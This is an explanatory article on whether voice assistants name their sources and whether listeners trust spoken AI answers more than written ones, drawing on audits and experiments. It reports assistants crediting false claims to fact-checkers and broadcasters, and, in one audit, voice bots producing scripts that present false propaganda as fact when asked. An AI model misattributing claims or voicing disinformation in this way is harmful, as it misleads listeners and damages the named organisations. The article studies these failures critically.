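# Source attribution and trust in spoken AI answers

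## What a spoken answer leaves out

Source attribution in a spoken answer means telling the listener where the information came from. People who type a question into a search engine or chatbot usually see details about the source beside the answer, such as a site name, a link or a date. People who use a voice assistant (Amazon's Alexa, Apple's Siri, the voice mode of OpenAI's ChatGPT) hear these details only if the assistant says them aloud. Researchers ask whether listeners trust an answer more than people who read the same words, whether listeners are worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, and whether they later misremember where the information came from.

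Many people now get spoken answers from AI. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) that more than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT, although that figure includes people who only dictate their questions.

### One question, answered twice

Suppose someone in Leeds searches on a phone for how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. The top result is the *Home food fact checker* from the Food Standards Agency, the British regulator, which advises eating refrigerated rice within 24 hours. The page shows that it was last updated on 17 July 2025. The second result, *Leftovers and Food Safety* from the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), allows three to four days for leftovers. The third, Chowhound's *How Long Is Rice Good For In The Fridge?*, cites a USDA app that gives rice four to six days. The person can see from the results that the sources disagree.

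Now the same person asks aloud, hands wet, and the assistant replies: "Cooked rice keeps for one day in the fridge."

| | On the screen | In the spoken answer |
|---|---|---|
| Site name | Food Standards Agency | None |
| Link | One for each result | None |
| Date | 17 July 2025 | None |
| Rival results | 24 hours, 3 to 4 days, 4 to 6 days | One figure |
| Rereading | At any time | Only by asking again |

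A claim's provenance is the publisher, author, document and date behind it. A provenance cue is anything in the presentation that indicates the provenance to the user, such as a link, a site name, a date or a spoken "according to". The spoken reply about rice contains no provenance cues.

The last two rows of the table have more to do with sound itself. Speech is linear and transient, as Pathiyan Cherumanal, Scholer and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards Investigating Biases in Spoken Conversational Search*, and a listener cannot look back over several documents. Their paper proposes an experiment and reports no results, but the design gives an idea of how much has to be cut for speech. In an earlier study, people saw ten results per topic on a screen. For the spoken version, the researchers reduced the number to four and asked for summaries of under 30 words each.

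Written answers can leave out sources too. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) examined 368,644 chatbot answers that contained a checkable claim or recommendation and received a user reply. They detected language invoking research, experts or some other outside authority in 31.9% of the answers, and a written-out web address in 1.33%. Their detector overcounts such language, and a correction based on a small audit lowers the 31.9% to about 21%, which is still about 16 times the share with an address. The records may also lack links that users saw at the time. ChatGPT's sources have become harder to spot because users now have to open a menu to reach them, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI Makes The ChatGPT Sources Less Visible*.

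Some spoken answers also come with text on a screen. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Voice* explains that replies appear as text in the chat while the user hears them. But the conversation also continues when the phone is locked, and drivers can hold one through Apple's CarPlay. Modality (whether a person hears or reads the words) is therefore separate from the number of provenance cues the person gets. If an experiment gives links to readers but not to listeners, it changes both at once, and researchers can't tell which one caused a difference in the results.

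### How the answer is made, and where the source drops out

OpenAI's *Voice agents*, a guide for developers, includes a design with three stages. Software turns the user's speech into text, a language model writes a reply, and more software turns the reply into speech. The original ChatGPT Voice worked this way, and OpenAI has since conceded that "information could be lost across models". Its newer voice model, GPT-Live, listens and speaks within a single model and hands questions that need a web search to a second model in the background. This removes some of the handoffs, but one remains between the model that searches for sources and the model that speaks to the user.

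Speech recognition comes first, and its mistakes seldom affect provenance unless the question names a source. If someone asks what the Food Standards Agency advises and the software mishears the name, the search may not be limited to that agency.

The model then either retrieves information or recalls it from training. With OpenAI's web search tool for developers, the model can search or not, depending on the question. GPT-Live can handle some requests without consulting the background model. OpenAI's *Prompting GPT-Live* advises developers to list which kinds of question go to the background model and which the voice model can handle alone.

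When a model searches for an answer, the search tool can return every address the model consulted. This list is often longer than the list of citations, so even an on-screen answer may not name all its sources. When a model answers from what it learned in training, there is no such list. Training adjusts the model's numerical weights slightly for each of an enormous number of texts, and the weights don't record which text contributed what. A sentence about rice may draw on official advice, recipe blogs and forum arguments together. There may be no single source to name, and an assistant that names one anyway may be making it up. Biswas and Lin cite *Mata v. Avianca*, in which an American federal court sanctioned lawyers for submitting court opinions that an AI system had invented.

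A spoken answer can lose most of its source information when its text is composed, and one of several reasons is technical. When OpenAI's model answers from a search, its output contains the wording of the answer and a separate list of annotations giving each source's address, title and position in the text. Developers must make the citations "clearly visible and clickable", a rule that has no obvious equivalent in sound. Sample code in OpenAI's *Citation Formatting* removes the citation markers from the text. An app with a screen can put them back as links, but if an app sends only the cleaned text to a loudspeaker, the listener doesn't get the citations.

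Attribution can also be lost in the handoff to GPT-Live. Citations reach the developer's app as data events, and OpenAI advises developers to keep text formatted for display in the background system and give the voice model "the relevant facts". Developers who run their own background system can write a line for GPT-Live to speak, but OpenAI trained the model to paraphrase such lines, so a phrase like "according to the Food Standards Agency" may be lost.

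Length is another constraint. For products whose answers run too long, OpenAI suggests an optional instruction to answer routine questions in one or two short sentences. The sample code in OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) includes an instruction for the background model to "Reply in two short spoken sentences". The reply about rice is nine words long. A full attribution, "According to the Food Standards Agency, on a page updated in July 2025", would add thirteen words and more than double its length.

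Speech synthesis, the last stage, handles web addresses badly. In a post on OpenAI's developer forum titled *The voice model reads URLs aloud literally*, a developer complained of hearing "https colon slash slash" and asked for the model to speak a friendly version of the address or skip it. Skipping the address is simpler, but it removes the listener's cue to the source.

All this comes from one company's documentation, which shows where a source can drop out but includes little about how often it does. When GPT-Live came out in July 2026, Search Engine Journal noted that OpenAI's announcement did not specify whether a spoken answer from a web search names its sources, shows them on the screen or omits them, a question that only audits of real assistants can settle.

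### Who is speaking, where the claim came from, and whether it is true

People often confuse these three questions. In the kitchen in Leeds, the assistant is speaking, and the source, meaning whoever originated the claim, is the Food Standards Agency. It is harder to say whether the claim is true. The agency reasons that spores of the bacterium *Bacillus cereus* can survive cooking, and that leaving rice at room temperature gives the bacteria time to make it unsafe. How long a chilled portion stays safe depends partly on how fast it cooled and how much risk one accepts, and two government bodies have set different limits.

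An answer can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. "Three to four days, according to the US Department of Agriculture" is accurately attributed, but a British listener who follows it goes against British advice. "One day", with no source, agrees with the British advice but gives the listener no way to find that out.

Speech also makes it harder to keep the assistant and the source apart. Biswas and Lin distinguish words that merely suggest evidence, such as "according to the agency's official notice", from material that the user can inspect, such as a link to the notice. Spoken attribution, which names the source of a claim aloud in the answer, can supply only the words. It tells listeners where they might look, but until they do, they rely on the assistant for the claim, the name of the source and the description of what it contains, so their belief in the source depends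 on their belief in the assistant.

### Trusting more and telling apart less

Credibility is a person's attitude to a particular message, measured by how accurate and believable they rate it, typically on a scale from 1 to 7. Whether the person then eats the rice is behaviour, called reliance, and either can change without the other.

An average credibility rating hides something that matters a good deal here. Imagine an experiment in which half the answers are true and half are false. One group reads them and another hears them, and their ratings come out as follows (the numbers are invented):

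| | True answers | False answers | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | 6 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Listeners | 6 | 5.5 | 5.75 | 0.5 |

The last column shows discernment, which is the difference between a person's credibility ratings for accurate and inaccurate messages. Listeners in this example trust the answers more on average than readers do, but they discern much less because all of their extra trust goes to false answers. If they had rated true answers 6.75 and false ones 4.75, their average would still be 5.75, but their discernment would equal the readers'.

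*Democrats are better than Republicans at discerning true and false news*, a study of news headlines, distinguishes the ability to tell true from false (discernment) from the tendency to answer "true" or "false" whatever the item (response bias). *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a meta-analysis, also measures discernment separately from overall scepticism, and found that the presence of a source had no statistically significant effect on either. These findings concern news headlines rather than an assistant's answers, but they are a reason to test whether a provenance cue helps instead of assuming that it does.

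Listeners can trust answers more and also judge them better. This would happen if their trust ratings rose from 5 to 6 for true answers and stayed at 4 for false ones. Higher trust is a mistake only when the answers do not deserve it, and finding that out requires knowing how often the assistant is right.

Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust in answers matches how often those answers are right. Measuring it fully requires both the person's stated confidence and a count of correct answers. Someone who reports 90% confidence in each of 20 answers, of which 14 are right, is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Rating scales don't allow this calculation, because nobody can say what share of correct answers would justify a trust rating of 5.5 out of 7. A study that collects only ratings can find that listeners trust answers more than readers do, or are worse at telling good answers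 from bad ones, but it can't measure how far either group's trust is out of line with the assistant's accuracy.

A listener's confidence can be well calibrated without separating right answers from wrong ones. If an assistant is right three times in four, a listener who gives every answer 75% confidence is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell which answers are wrong. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) therefore measures both how far people's confidence in a model's answers departs from the model's actual accuracy and how well that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Models' own confidence scores have the same problem. In a scenario from *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), the scores were well calibrated overall, but using them to cut the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding more than half of the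 valid answers. An assistant that used such scores to warn listeners about wrong answers would therefore also warn them about many right ones.

Experiments on credibility use different scales, and researchers often compare them through Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual ratings spread). If the standard deviation in the invented experiment were 1.5, the gap between 5 and 5.75 would give

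d = (5.75 − 5) / 1.5 = 0.5.

By convention, a d of about 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. If ratings in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, the average listener gives a higher rating than about 69% of readers when d is 0.5, and about 58% when d is 0.2. Because d is based on average ratings, it would be 0.5 whether the extra trust went to true answers, false ones or both.

Ratings also capture only the moment of hearing. A week later, the person in Leeds may remember "one day in the fridge" and have to work out where it came from, which psychologists call source monitoring. This can end in source misattribution, when someone remembers the information but assigns it to the wrong origin. A hint may help a listener recall the agency's name after forgetting it, but only if they heard the name in the first place.

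## What voice assistants say about their sources

Researchers measure how often voice assistants name a source aloud by running audits, in which they ask an assistant a set of questions, record the answers and check them. The best count of spoken attribution comes from a 2019 audit of Alexa. A more recent audit of voice assistants counted false claims instead, and the best figures on wrongly named sources come from written answers.

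### How often Alexa named a source in 2019

Dambanemuya and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Auditing the Information Quality of News-Related Queries on the Alexa Voice Assistant*, wanted to question Alexa in ordinary people's words. They took 144 topics from Google's trending searches over a week in August 2019 and paid 111 crowd workers to write how they would ask Alexa about them. Most of the 2,160 wordings were requests for something specific, such as whether Tommy Lee was currently married. The researchers picked the four most common wordings that would fit any topic: "What happened to…?", "What is going on with…?", "Can you tell me about…?" and "What is new with…?"

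For two weeks from 28 October 2019, the researchers combined these four wordings with each day's top 20 trending searches in the United States. Alexa did not accept questions as text, so a synthetic voice read them to an Echo Plus speaker in a quiet room, and software transcribed the replies. The researchers shuffled the questions and left a minute between them to reduce the chance that one question would affect Alexa's answer to the next. Alexa responded to 1,024 of the 1,112 questions.

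Alexa gave no source in 60.4% of its responses. It credited Wikipedia in 18.6% and other sources in 6.4%, including Reuters, the film database IMDb and Amazon's own customers. In the other 14.6% it said that it could not find the information. Excluding those, Alexa named a source in about 29% of its answers. News organisations supplied only 1.4% of the responses, all from Reuters or The Washington Post, although the questions were about that day's news.

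It is not quite clear what these are percentages of. The 2021 paper gives them as shares of the 777 responses in which Alexa had understood the question. Dambanemuya and Diakopoulos's earlier version from 2020, *Alexa, what is going on with the impeachment?*, gives the same figures as shares of all 1,024 responses. The larger total fits better, because The Washington Post's share was 0.2%. That could be two responses out of 1,024, but no whole number of responses out of 777 rounds to 0.2%.

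Alexa's answers were usually accurate even when it named no source. When an answer was relevant to the question, it was accurate 99.4% of the time. The researchers checked accuracy against whatever reliable material they could find. They measured how often Alexa named a source, but did not check whether that source contained the claim.

The wording of a question affected both the answer and its source. "Can you tell me about…?" produced the fewest unsourced responses and the most from Wikipedia. It also produced the highest share of relevant answers (80% of those where Alexa understood the question, compared with 62% for "What is new with…?"). For example, Alexa drew on the Wikipedia article about Jeff Sessions, a former US attorney general, when asked to tell the user about him, but found nothing when asked what was new with him.

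For someone who wants the news, an answer that names its source can be less useful than one that doesn't. The audit took place while the House of Representatives was investigating Donald Trump. When the researchers asked Alexa "What is going on with the impeachment?", it credited a Wikipedia article and described demands for impeachment going back to George Washington. When they asked "What is new with the impeachment?", it named no source but reported that two State Department officials were about to testify.

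These findings cover one device, on its factory settings, over two weeks. Amazon has since introduced Alexa+, which it says passes each request to one of several language models, including Anthropic's Claude. The 60% figure therefore applies to the earlier version of Alexa and is weak evidence of how often Alexa+ names its sources.

### False claims credited to fact-checkers

An assistant can name a real source, even the right page, and still get the attribution wrong. In *Amazon’s Alexa has been giving more incorrect answers attributed to fact checkers* (2024), the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact describes asking Alexa about claims that other fact-checkers had already examined. One question was whether the US Food and Drug Administration had said there was no scientific evidence that mpox exists. Alexa began its reply with "From aap.com.au" and stated that the agency had said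 so. The website belongs to the Australian Associated Press (AAP), which had published a fact check explaining that the claim was false.

Full Fact found five answers of this kind in a day of testing. Alexa credited four to the AAP and one to VERA Files, a fact-checking website in the Philippines. In the answer credited to VERA Files, Alexa said that the former dictator Ferdinand Marcos owned gold bars at the Bank of England, a claim VERA Files had found to be untrue. Earlier the same month, Full Fact had reported wrong answers that seemed to come from its own fact checks, on subjects from MPs' expenses to the Northern Lights.

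Amazon said its systems had pulled the answers "out of context" from pages that state a false claim to debunk it. Software that looks for the passage closest to a question can easily make this mistake. A fact check has to repeat the claim, often in much the same words a person would use to ask about it, and the verdict may come in another sentence. If the software extracts only the claim, the listener hears the opposite of what the page concludes.

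Another error came from a missing date. Full Fact asked Alexa whether Apple had said it would remove the messaging app Telegram from iPhones, and Alexa replied that, according to the website 3u.com, Apple had removed it. Full Fact suspected that the answer came from a 2018 article, written when the claim was true. Giving the year as well as the website's name would have helped a listener notice the problem.

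Full Fact did not report how many questions it asked, so readers can't calculate an error rate from its findings. Many of its tests produced no error, and in some of them Alexa cited the fact checks accurately. Amazon said that Alexa had given the wrong answers "a very small number of times". Amazon corrected the five answers within a day. It had also corrected the errors that Full Fact reported earlier in the month, but new questions had then produced more errors of the same kind.

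A wrong attribution can be worse than none. Listeners who hear an unsourced answer have only the assistant's word for it, though how they react to a missing source is a question for experiments. Adding "From aap.com.au" attaches a fact-checking organisation's reputation to a claim that the organisation had rejected. People who trust fact-checkers may be the most likely to believe the claim. The error also harms the fact-checkers. Celine Samson of VERA Files said it "makes us sound like purveyors of disinformation".

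Naming a source does help, but only if the listener checks it. Anyone who looked up the AAP's page would have found the correction, whereas an unsourced answer gives the listener nothing to look up. However, someone who has just heard that a fact-checker confirmed a claim has little reason to check.

### How often written answers get the source wrong

The largest study of sourcing errors is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, carried out with the BBC. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions about the news to the free versions of ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity, an AI search engine. They entered each question in a new chat and saved the text of the answer and its web addresses. The study doesn't describe any spoken answers, so its figures apply to speech only by analogy.

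Journalists at the broadcasters then rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them, and found significant sourcing problems in 31%. That category covers sources that did not support the claim, unverifiable claims about sources, and answers with no source, so it is broader than wrong attribution. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the overall figure would be about 18%.

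Gemini's most common fault, and the one that matters most for speech, is to attribute information to a named broadcaster with a phrase such as "according to", then link to a different organisation or give no direct link. The journalists noted this in 54% of Gemini's answers, and in no more than 4% of any other assistant's. When the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked how the recent Los Angeles fires had started, Gemini gave a breakdown of the causes "according to CBC News" but listed five sources, none of them from CBC.

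Readers of that answer could see that the links did not match the named source. If a voice assistant had read the answer aloud without the links, listeners would have heard "according to CBC News" and nothing to contradict it.

Perplexity found nothing on the website of the Georgian public broadcaster, GPB, about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute. It concluded that, according to the website, he had not, although the website had taken no position on the question.

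Two features of the study may have raised the error rates. Each question began with an instruction to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible, and the EBU suspects that this prompted Gemini to name the broadcaster whether or not it had used the broadcaster's material. People who ask a plain question may hear fewer of these mentions. The raters also worked for the organisations whose journalism the answers were meant to draw on, and could have been stricter than outsiders, although hiding the assistants' names kept them from favouring one product.

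The assistants have changed a good deal since those answers, which date from May and June 2025. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, published in August 2026, reports a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims. They put 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian propaganda to six chatbots in writing. On average, the chatbots debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time.

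Some attributions were still wrong. When asked about a claim that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed it to a report in the French magazine Le Point. The magazine had published no such report. Pro-Russian websites had spread a video that imitated its branding, and the chatbot repeated the false attribution. Its warning that it could find no official confirmation came only in the sixth paragraph. A voice assistant that shortened the answer to two sentences could easily drop the warning and keep the magazine's name.

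NPR also cites a Washington University in St. Louis study of the AI summaries at the top of Google's search results. The cited sources did not support about one in nine of the factual claims. Most of those claims lacked a citation, and a small fraction were made up. This is much better than the figures for Gemini in 2025, but this study counted single claims and the Gemini study counted whole answers, so they do not show how much Google's products have improved.

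### False claims in spoken answers

NewsGuard has also audited voice assistants. In *Risky AI*, Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) tested ChatGPT Voice, Google's Gemini Live and Alexa+ on 20 false claims, five each about health, US politics, world news and foreign disinformation. They used three prompts for each claim: an innocent one asking whether it was true, a leading one that assumed it was true and asked how or why it had happened, and a malign one asking for a script presenting it as fact. Each assistant received 60 prompts, and the table gives the number of times it repeated the false claim.

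| Prompt | ChatGPT Voice | Gemini Live | Alexa+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent | 1 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leading | 2 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Malign | 10 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Total | 13 of 60 | 14 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

NewsGuard's article gives contradictory failure rates for the malign prompts. Its opening gives 45% for ChatGPT and 50% for Gemini, but a later paragraph reverses them. The table uses 50% for ChatGPT and 45% for Gemini, which is how The Decoder's *ChatGPT and Gemini voice bots are easy to trick into spreading falsehoods* describes NewsGuard's chart. These rates match the published totals of 13 for ChatGPT and 14 for Gemini, whereas the reverse would give 12 and 15.

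The totals of 22% and 23% overstate the risk to someone who just asks a question. Most failures came from requests for a false script, and each of the two assistants failed on only one in 20 innocent prompts. With so few prompts, the true rate could be much higher or lower. The leading prompts are perhaps more worrying, because people often ask about a rumour as though it were true, and Gemini went along with four of the leading prompts.

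The malign prompts matter more for people who hear the recording later. In one test, ChatGPT produced a radio segment reporting that Algerian media had leaked a document about French preparations for war. The story was false, and the reference to Algerian media was part of the claim NewsGuard had asked ChatGPT to promote. Anyone who found the clip online would hear a professional-sounding voice name a source that the prompt's writer had chosen.

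NewsGuard counted repeated falsehoods but did not measure how often the assistants named a source or whether they named the right one. An assistant could pass every test without mentioning a source, or repeat a false claim and correctly name the website that published it. The audit also treated a refusal to answer as a pass, so Alexa+'s score of zero does not mean that it gave 60 correct answers, although it often explained why a claim was false.

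Amazon attributes the result partly to its sources. Leila Rouhi, an Amazon vice president, told NewsGuard that the company had partnered with the Associated Press, Reuters, The New York Times, The Washington Post, Forbes and more than 200 local newspapers to inform Alexa+'s answers. She also mentioned "comprehensive guardrails" against inaccurate content. NewsGuard's subheading presents the audit as evidence that access to accurate news can prevent false claims. The audit can't show this, because it did not compare Alexa+ with and without the licensed articles, and the guardrails could also explain the result. Blachez and colleagues themselves note that the three companies disclose too little about their systems to explain the differences.

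Licensing an article does not oblige the assistant to credit it aloud either. Amazon's help page *What Is Briefing with Alexa+?* says that its news briefings draw on articles from its partners, but does not mention whether the voice names the newspaper behind each item.

### What listeners can see during and after an answer

In their 2026 help pages, the companies explain in some detail how users can reread a spoken answer, but they give much less information on how to find its source.

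The Review Alexa History feature in the Alexa app contains recordings of the user's requests, transcripts of those requests as Alexa interpreted them, and Alexa's responses. Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs* suggests using it to recall an earlier answer, such as the name of a restaurant. Amazon's description of the feature does not mention sources, so a user who looks up an unsourced answer there may still not find its source.

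Gemini Live users can turn on captions during a conversation and get a transcript when they end it, according to Google's *Talk naturally with Gemini Live*. A separate Google help page, *View related sources from Gemini Apps*, explains that some Gemini responses have a Sources button that opens a panel of links, and that responses without the button have no links. Neither page mentions the other's topic, so it is unclear whether the button appears in the transcript of a spoken conversation.

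MacRumors reported in June 2026, before the release of iOS 27 for iPhone, that Apple's new Siri could search the web for current information to answer questions. Like ChatGPT's and Gemini's answers, Siri's can therefore come from web pages that a listener might want to know about.

OpenAI will retire two older ChatGPT Voice modes on 11 December 2026 and move their users to Live, which runs on GPT-Live. The chat keeps a transcript after a conversation, but OpenAI warns that it may not exactly match what the user or ChatGPT said. Listeners therefore can't entirely rely on the transcript to check whether the voice mentioned a source such as the Food Standards Agency.

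OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* says that answers based on a web search "may include citations" and that users can select a Sources button "when available". Neither the page nor OpenAI's announcement of GPT-Live explains what happens to citations in a voice conversation. The page advises users to open a cited source and check that it supports the answer. To do this, someone listening through CarPlay would have to park and then find a citation in the chat.

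## Whether people believe spoken answers more than written ones

In the most direct test, people who heard an answer believed it more than people who read the same words, by about a fifth of a point on a seven-point scale. Most of the increase was in belief in false answers. Studies of shopping, risk and quiz answers mostly find an advantage for speech too, but they measure influence more often than belief, and several of their comparisons show no difference.

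### The same words, read or heard

In *Is Hearing Really Believing?*, Gaiser and Utz (2024) ran two online experiments, with 399 and 398 people living in Germany. They preregistered both, filing their analysis plans in advance. They used the first experiment to investigate open questions about hearing and reading, and the second to test the answers.

Participants learned they would get results from a new service called Yoursearch. One group believed it was a search engine and read each answer as a single search result. The other believed it was a smart speaker and played a recording of the same text in Alexa's voice.

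Each person received six answers: two about health (such as the dangers of e-cigarettes), two about plain facts (such as the number of bones in the body) and two about what to do in a particular situation. In each pair, one answer was accurate and the other contained false information. For example, the advice on stopping a nosebleed was correct, but the advice on meeting a wolf included feeding it.

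The researchers also randomly varied whether an answer credited a credible source (such as a public authority or broadcaster), a weak source (such as a lifestyle magazine or question-and-answer site), or no source. After each answer, participants rated from 1 to 7 how well the words "authentic", "believable" and "accurate" described it. The credibility score was the average of the three ratings.

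In the first experiment, listeners gave an average rating of 5.66 and readers 5.44 (d = 0.26). In the second, the averages were 5.75 and 5.54 (d = 0.25). If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average listener gave a higher rating than about 60% of readers.

Even that may slightly overstate the effect. The standard deviations printed beside the first two averages, 1.11 and 1.31, are too large to produce a d of 0.26. They seem to describe single ratings, which vary more than one person's average over six answers. With these standard deviations, d is about 0.18 for the same gap and about 0.17 for the gap in the second experiment.

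Participants also rated the service as a whole. In the first experiment, the smart speaker scored 5.21 and the search engine 4.89. In the second, the scores were closer, at 5.02 and 4.84, and the difference could be due to chance (p = .06, the probability of a gap at least this large if hearing answers instead of reading them made no difference). The effect on individual answers appeared in both experiments, but the evidence that people trust the device more is weaker.

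### Most of the extra belief went to false answers

To see whether listeners were worse at telling right from wrong, Gaiser and Utz fitted a statistical model to the ratings. In the first experiment it estimated credibility as

5.73 + 0.12 (if heard) − 0.57 (if false) + 0.21 (if both heard and false).

The starting value of 5.73 is the rating for an accurate answer on a screen. People rated false written answers 0.57 points lower than accurate ones, but they rated false spoken answers only 0.57 − 0.21 = 0.36 points lower. These differences are the two groups' discernment. The table gives the models' predicted ratings for both experiments.

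| | Accurate answers | False answers | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, readers | 5.73 | 5.16 | 0.57 |
| Experiment 1, listeners | 5.85 | 5.49 | 0.36 |
| Experiment 2, readers | 5.75 | 5.25 | 0.50 |
| Experiment 2, listeners | 5.86 | 5.55 | 0.31 |

Listeners believed accurate answers 0.12 points more than readers did in the first experiment and 0.11 points more in the second, and either difference could be due to chance. They believed false answers 0.33 and 0.30 points more. Roughly three-quarters of the listeners' extra belief was therefore in false answers, and their discernment was a little over three-fifths of the readers'. This is a milder version of the result in the earlier invented experiment, where all the extra trust was in false answers.

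The readers were also poor at telling true answers from false ones. Both groups rated the false answers above 5 on average, well towards the believable end of the scale. The gap between ratings of true and false answers could have been as large as six points, but for readers it was about half a point. The two groups' gaps differed by around 0.2 points, which is small compared with how far both fell short of six. That difference is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.05 to 0.36 in the first experiment.

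Each participant judged only three false answers, and the statistical models allow for differences between people but not between questions. If one of the three sounded especially plausible in Alexa's voice, it could explain much of the result. The result held for new people in the second experiment, but that experiment reused the same answers, so it doesn't show whether the result holds for other false answers.

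Gaiser and Utz expected people who cared about a topic to be better at spotting errors, but in the first experiment the gap between accurate and false answers was larger among people who cared less. The researchers suggest that the information was new to these people, so they read or listened carefully, while others skimmed what they thought they already knew.

### A missing source did not count against the voice

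The results on sources bear most directly on assistants that leave them out. These are the average credibility ratings from the first experiment:

| | Credible source | Weak source | No source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | 5.65 | 5.30 | 5.37 |
| Listeners | 5.80 | 5.40 | 5.79 |

Readers rated answers without a source much like answers from a weak source, while listeners rated them much like answers from a credible source. Listeners did so again in the second experiment, giving unsourced answers 5.91 and credibly sourced ones 5.81. In both experiments, listeners rated unsourced answers higher than readers did (d = 0.34 and d = 0.27).

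Listeners did consider the sources they heard, since their ratings in the first experiment fell by 0.4 points when the voice named a weak one. But they didn't mark the answer down when the voice named no source. Gaiser and Utz conclude that people with voice output hardly notice when cues about the source are missing.

Habit may be part of the reason. A search result nearly always shows a site name, so one without a name looks odd. Alexa named a source in about 29% of its answers in the 2019 audit, so an unsourced answer from Alexa would have sounded normal to anyone who had used it. The experiments did not test this explanation.

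The ratings give companies that make assistants an incentive to leave out weak sources. If an answer about rice comes from a lifestyle magazine, naming the magazine makes the answer less credible, while omitting the source does not. An assistant that omitted only its weak sources would seem more credible than one that named every source.

*Hearing is Believing?* (2026), IWM's news item on the doctoral thesis Gaiser did at the institute, repeats the main finding that people rate identical information as more credible when they hear it than when they read it, even when it cites no source. Both experiments support this finding. They give less support to the stronger claim that leaving out a source harms written answers but not spoken ones, because the paper is inconsistent on that point.

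### Where the paper's figures disagree

The text on the first experiment reports the same average (5.79) and standard deviation (0.97) for three groups of ratings: accurate answers that people read, accurate answers that they heard, and spoken answers without a source. The third figure agrees with the model of source effects, but the first two look like a copying error, because the overall averages fit the accuracy model better. If readers' ratings averaged 5.44 overall and 5.16 for false answers, their average for accurate answers must have been about 5.72, close to the model's 5.73. The same calculation for listeners gives 5.84, close to the model's 5.85.

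The error makes the effect look bigger than it was. Subtracting from 5.79 for both groups gives a discernment of 0.63 for readers and 0.31 for listeners, a difference of 0.32 instead of 0.21.

The disagreement between the text and the table in the second experiment is harder to resolve. According to the text, the effect of a source did not differ significantly between readers and listeners (p = .17). Readers gave 5.60 to answers with a credible source and 5.58 to answers without one, so they barely penalised the omission. But the table for the same analysis shows a penalty of 0.19 points for unsourced answers among readers and an offsetting bonus of 0.28 for listeners, which is clearly significant (p = .006).

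These results can't both come from the same model. The p-value of .17 comes from a joint test of two terms, one for weak sources and one for missing sources. A joint test statistic of this kind must be at least as large as the squared statistic for either term alone. The bonus of 0.28 and its confidence interval imply a squared statistic of about 7.5, but the joint statistic in the text is 3.52. In the first experiment, where the bonus was 0.31, the joint statistic was 15.31.

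The text and the table may rest on different data. With 398 people rating six answers each, there should be 2,388 ratings, but the table lists 399 people throughout, with 2,394 ratings in the accuracy model and 2,263 in the source model. The accuracy results for this experiment also differ a little, as the averages in the text put discernment at 0.60 for readers and 0.38 for listeners, rather than 0.50 and 0.31. The ratio between the groups is almost the same either way, so the accuracy finding still holds.

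The University of Tübingen's catalogue entry for Gaiser and Utz mentions no correction. Their data and analysis script are public, so another researcher could resolve the discrepancy by running the script. Until then, it is safer to rely on the finding in both versions that listeners rated unsourced answers no lower than credibly sourced ones. It remains unclear whether readers reliably rate unsourced answers lower.

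### A search engine against a smart speaker

The wording was identical for the two groups, but the group that read the answers thought it was judging a search engine, while the group that heard them thought it was judging a smart speaker. People may hold different opinions of the two products whether they read or hear the answers. A third group, reading a transcript of the smart speaker's answers, would have helped to separate the effect of sound from the effect of the label.

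The voice is another complication, because some participants probably knew Alexa's and may have had expectations of it. *Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2024) examines how human-like cues affect trust in language models, and Utz has warned that conversation with an assistant makes it appear more credible. Gaiser and Utz's participants only played a recording, without any conversation, and gave it their full attention, which someone cooking dinner would not. The researchers suspect that people are even less critical in daily life.

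Earlier findings on belief were mixed. Gaiser and Utz cite studies in which people found television news more credible than newspapers, and others in which people judged online news more favourably as text than as audio or video. They also cite an experiment by Sundar, Molina and Cho on messaging apps, where video was more credible than audio or text but audio and text did not differ significantly. This last result is a fairly close precedent because the experiment also compared spoken and written messages on a phone or computer.

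Mariadassou, Bechler and Levav (2019) also found no significant difference in how much listeners and readers believed news headlines, in a poster titled *Recommendation Modality Affects Choice*. They gave 592 people headlines about bad events in various places, either as audio or as text. However, listeners found the places less appealing to visit than readers did (p = .029).

Hearing a claim may change what people want to do without changing how true they think it is. Most of the remaining studies are about reliance rather than credibility.

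### Taking a spoken recommendation

Mariadassou and colleagues tested headlines only in a side experiment. In their other studies, they recommended one of several options and then asked people to choose. In the first, 396 people picked from three products in each of several categories, and those who heard the recommendation followed it more often than those who read it. It made no difference whether the voice was human or an automated Google voice.

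In a study of 724 people, the researchers compared spoken recommendations with handwritten and typed ones. People followed the spoken advice more than the handwritten advice, even though the handwritten recommender seemed more human to them, which suggests that a human touch wasn't all that mattered. In another study, 778 people chose between two word games and then had to play the one they chose, so the decision had at least a small consequence. Spoken recommendations again had more influence.

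The published research that followed, *The Effect of Auditory and Visual Recommendations on Choice* (2023), covers five experiments with 6,103 adults, far more than took part in the credibility experiments. It also found that people follow spoken recommendations more than written ones, in both hypothetical and real choices. A recommendation to play a word game isn't a false claim, and nothing in the tasks shows that listeners chose badly, so the experiments don't show whether people follow bad advice more when it is spoken.

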